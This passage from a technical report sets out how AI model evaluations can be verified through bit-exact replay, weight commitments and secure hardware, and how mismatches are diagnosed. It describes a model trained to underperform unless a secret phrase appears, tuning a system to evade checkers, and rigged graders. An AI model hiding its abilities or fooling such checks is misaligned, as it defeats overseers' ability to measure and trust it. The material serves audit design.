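Failures caused by a weak prompt or missing tools replay exactly, so a matching replay can confirm a score that understates what the model can do. If a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks with the right tools but solves only 20 without them, all 80 failures will replay. Committing to the prompt in advance gives the other side a chance to object before the run, but it doesn't improve the prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency publish signed hashes of its model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software before it judges any applications. The agency then can't change its rules unnoticed, but the rules could still be bad. In a dispute between states, both sides would have to read the prompts and rubric, because they can't judge their quality from a hash.

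A model trained on the test questions may repeat memorised answers, and those answers also replay exactly. If the developer commits to the weights before an outsider writes the questions, it can't have trained that model on them, but the questions may still resemble older ones it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems they could find, and caution that this limits the risk without ruling it out.

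Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to answer hacking questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The ability would still be in the weights, but a test without the phrase would record only wrong answers. Each would be the model's true output, so a replay would match.

Schnabl and colleagues include models that intentionally underperform among the problems facing audits, citing a 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls making evaluations robust to such training "a very difficult open problem". It suggests that monitoring hardware inside AI chips might show that no such training took place, but that doing so without exposing private details would also be very difficult. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*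 (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a related threat, in which a company could change its system and then tune it to give the old answers to whatever questions a checker is likely to ask. None of these works measures how often developers mislead tests in these ways.

Because a replay facility already holds the committed weights, the two sides could agree to run new tests there with different prompts and tools, or to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If the copy's score jumped after very little training, the original model probably already had the ability.

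### The tested model and the deployed model

Even a perfect test of the right weights covers only the copy in the test facility. A public service also has system prompts, misuse filters and search tools, and the company can change any of these, or the weights, without changing the model's name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

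Ristea and Mavroudis measured how stable such names are. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code identifying the configuration that produced it, and the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes. Even names that include a date, which researchers often treat as frozen versions, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. This doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the code may also depend on the hardware and serving software, and OpenAI doesn't document its exact meaning. But an outsider can't use either the name or the code to confirm that today's system is the one an evaluator tested.

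Secure hardware could link the audited model to the one that serves the public. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the hardware that serves the public checks the hash of the weights against the audit, then signs a statement with every answer that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar scheme that also covers the system prompt, so changes to the model's standing instructions would be detectable.

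The main obstacles are cost and frequent updates. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as normal GPU inference, though they think suitable GPUs could reduce this to about five times. Reuel and colleagues list linking audited models to deployed ones as an open problem, and note that companies may change their systems more often than anyone can audit them.

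Replay can also help check whether a public service runs the tested weights. Inspectors could send ordinary requests to the service, and the facility could replay the answers with those weights. An exact match over several hundred tokens would be strong evidence that the service used the tested weights for that request. For an exact comparison, the company would have to run a deterministic service and release the seeds and settings. Otherwise, the inspectors could make only an approximate comparison. Their requests would also have to look like other users' requests, because otherwise the company could route only the inspectors' requests to the tested model.

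None of these methods would reveal a second model that the developer's government used in secret. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that could restrict a powerful model to approved machines with agreed safeguards, but the design depends on enclosures that a determined government can't tamper with.

### Repeatable but wrong

Qin and colleagues give an extreme example of a deterministic but useless program, which sets every logit to zero and always outputs token zero, whatever the prompt. This program would pass any bit-exact replay. Their proof for Vosti establishes that the engine repeats its results, but not that those results are numerically correct.

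A replay can match even when the agreed software has a fault. Suppose the software cuts off every prompt at 2,000 tokens, and 80 of the 1,000 questions are longer than that. The model never receives the end of those questions and gets most of them wrong. Both sides get the same wrong answers because they run the same software, and so would three clusters from three different suppliers.

Somebody could also plant a fault. A rigged grader might mark any answer correct if it contains a certain unusual phrase, and both sides would then reproduce the inflated score. A rigged comparison tool might report a match for every record. Checking the tool's hash wouldn't catch this, because it only confirms that both sides have the same tool.

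The parties can look for such faults before the test. They can give the comparison tool deliberately altered records to see whether it rejects them, grade a sample of answers by hand, and run some items through a second inference program written by different people. The second program's outputs won't match bit for bit, but a cut-off prompt would cause far larger differences than rounding does. Many of the differences will come from the programs' default settings rather than from faults. It is better to argue about these settings before the run, while neither side knows which choice would help it.

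### Reading a mismatch

A mismatch shows that something differed between the run and the replay, and the first point of difference narrows down the cause. The checker should make this comparison on the recorded text, not on newly generated text.

| What the checker finds | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|
| The input tokens differ | A new tokenizer or chat template, a date in the prompt, a changed tool result |
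| The logits differ from the start on nearly every item | The wrong weights or number format, another type or number of GPUs, another software version |
| The logits differ only on some items, or only later in the text | Different batches, prompt chunks or cached prefixes |
| Repeated replays differ from one another | Atomic adds, faulty memory |
| The logits match but a chosen token differs | Another sampling method, filter or draft model, or random draws that are out of step |
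| The texts match but the grades differ | Another extraction rule, a time limit in the grader |

A forged answer would usually fall under the fifth row, because the sampler wouldn't have chosen the edited token. The innocent causes in that row would normally affect many items, so a single wrong token in an otherwise perfect replay is highly suspicious.

Time limits can change a grade even when the transcripts are identical. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of the programs failed because they ran too long. That verdict depends on how fast the grading computer is running, so the same program can pass on one submission and fail on the next.

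When the logits differ, the two sides can look for the first operation that produced different numbers:

1. Replay the item again, on the same machine and on another, to rule out a passing hardware fault.
2. Use the stored hashes of the logits to find the first position where they differ.
3. Run the operator's original set-up again and confirm that it still gives the recorded result.
4. Run both set-ups from the beginning of the item to that position, and save a hash of the inputs and outputs of every operation.
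5. Compare the two lists of hashes from the top.

A pass with 400 operations produces 800 hashes, or about 26 kilobytes, so the comparison takes almost no time. The lists of hashes have to cover the earlier passes too, because a value in the KV cache can differ long before it changes a logit.

Qin and colleagues' division between engine and kernels helps investigators find the cause of the first mismatch. If an operation received the same inputs in both runs but gave different outputs, the cause is the kernel, its settings or the chip. If the inputs differ although every earlier operation matched, the engine supplied the wrong data, perhaps by reusing the wrong cached prefix. With Gemma3-4B, for example, the search might stop at an attention operation where both runs had the same tokens but used different kernels. The investigators could then check whether a longer request in the same batch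 had caused the switch.

Sometimes the operator's own set-up no longer reproduces the record. The checker can still change one setting at a time, such as the batch size or the attention library, and see whether the replay then matches the recorded bits. If one plausible change makes every mismatched item match, the operator probably described the set-up wrongly.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

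The search can also fail because the record is incomplete. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if nobody can identify the original system, the checker can't tell whether a failed repeat means that the claim was wrong, that the method differed or that the system has changed.

The operator keeps the record, which is a good reason to hold the operator responsible for any gaps. If a missing log excused a mismatch, a cheating operator could simply delete the log. However, honest operators lose data too. If the challenger won whenever something was missing, an inspectorate could lose a sound result because one disk failed, and challengers would search for gaps instead of forgeries.

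It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for whatever it agreed to keep. If the operator lost a batch log it had promised to store, the affected items should count as unverified. If the developer's state can't produce weights that only it held, that state shouldn't be able to overturn the inspectorate's score. If nobody thought to list the missing detail, the fairest remedy is to repeat the test with a new joint seed. The challenger should also first show that its equipment can reproduce the practice items, because otherwise the fault may be its own.

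A gap in the record needn't invalidate the whole score. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 records are unusable and the other 970 contain 600 correct answers. The score must then be between 60% and 63%, depending on how many answers in the unusable records were correct. The model still passes if the agreement requires 60%, but the parties need another test if it requires 61%.

The parties can also use the practice items to decide how much weight to give a mismatch. If 1,000 practice replays all matched, the rate of innocent mismatches is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, 57 honest replays would have a 16% chance of producing at least one mismatch, but less than a 0.1% chance of producing three or more. If 50 results were forged, the sample would contain about three of them. One mismatch should therefore lead to an investigation, and three should oblige the operator to find an innocent explanation. This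 calculation assumes faults occur independently, but a single bad machine could cause all three mismatches.
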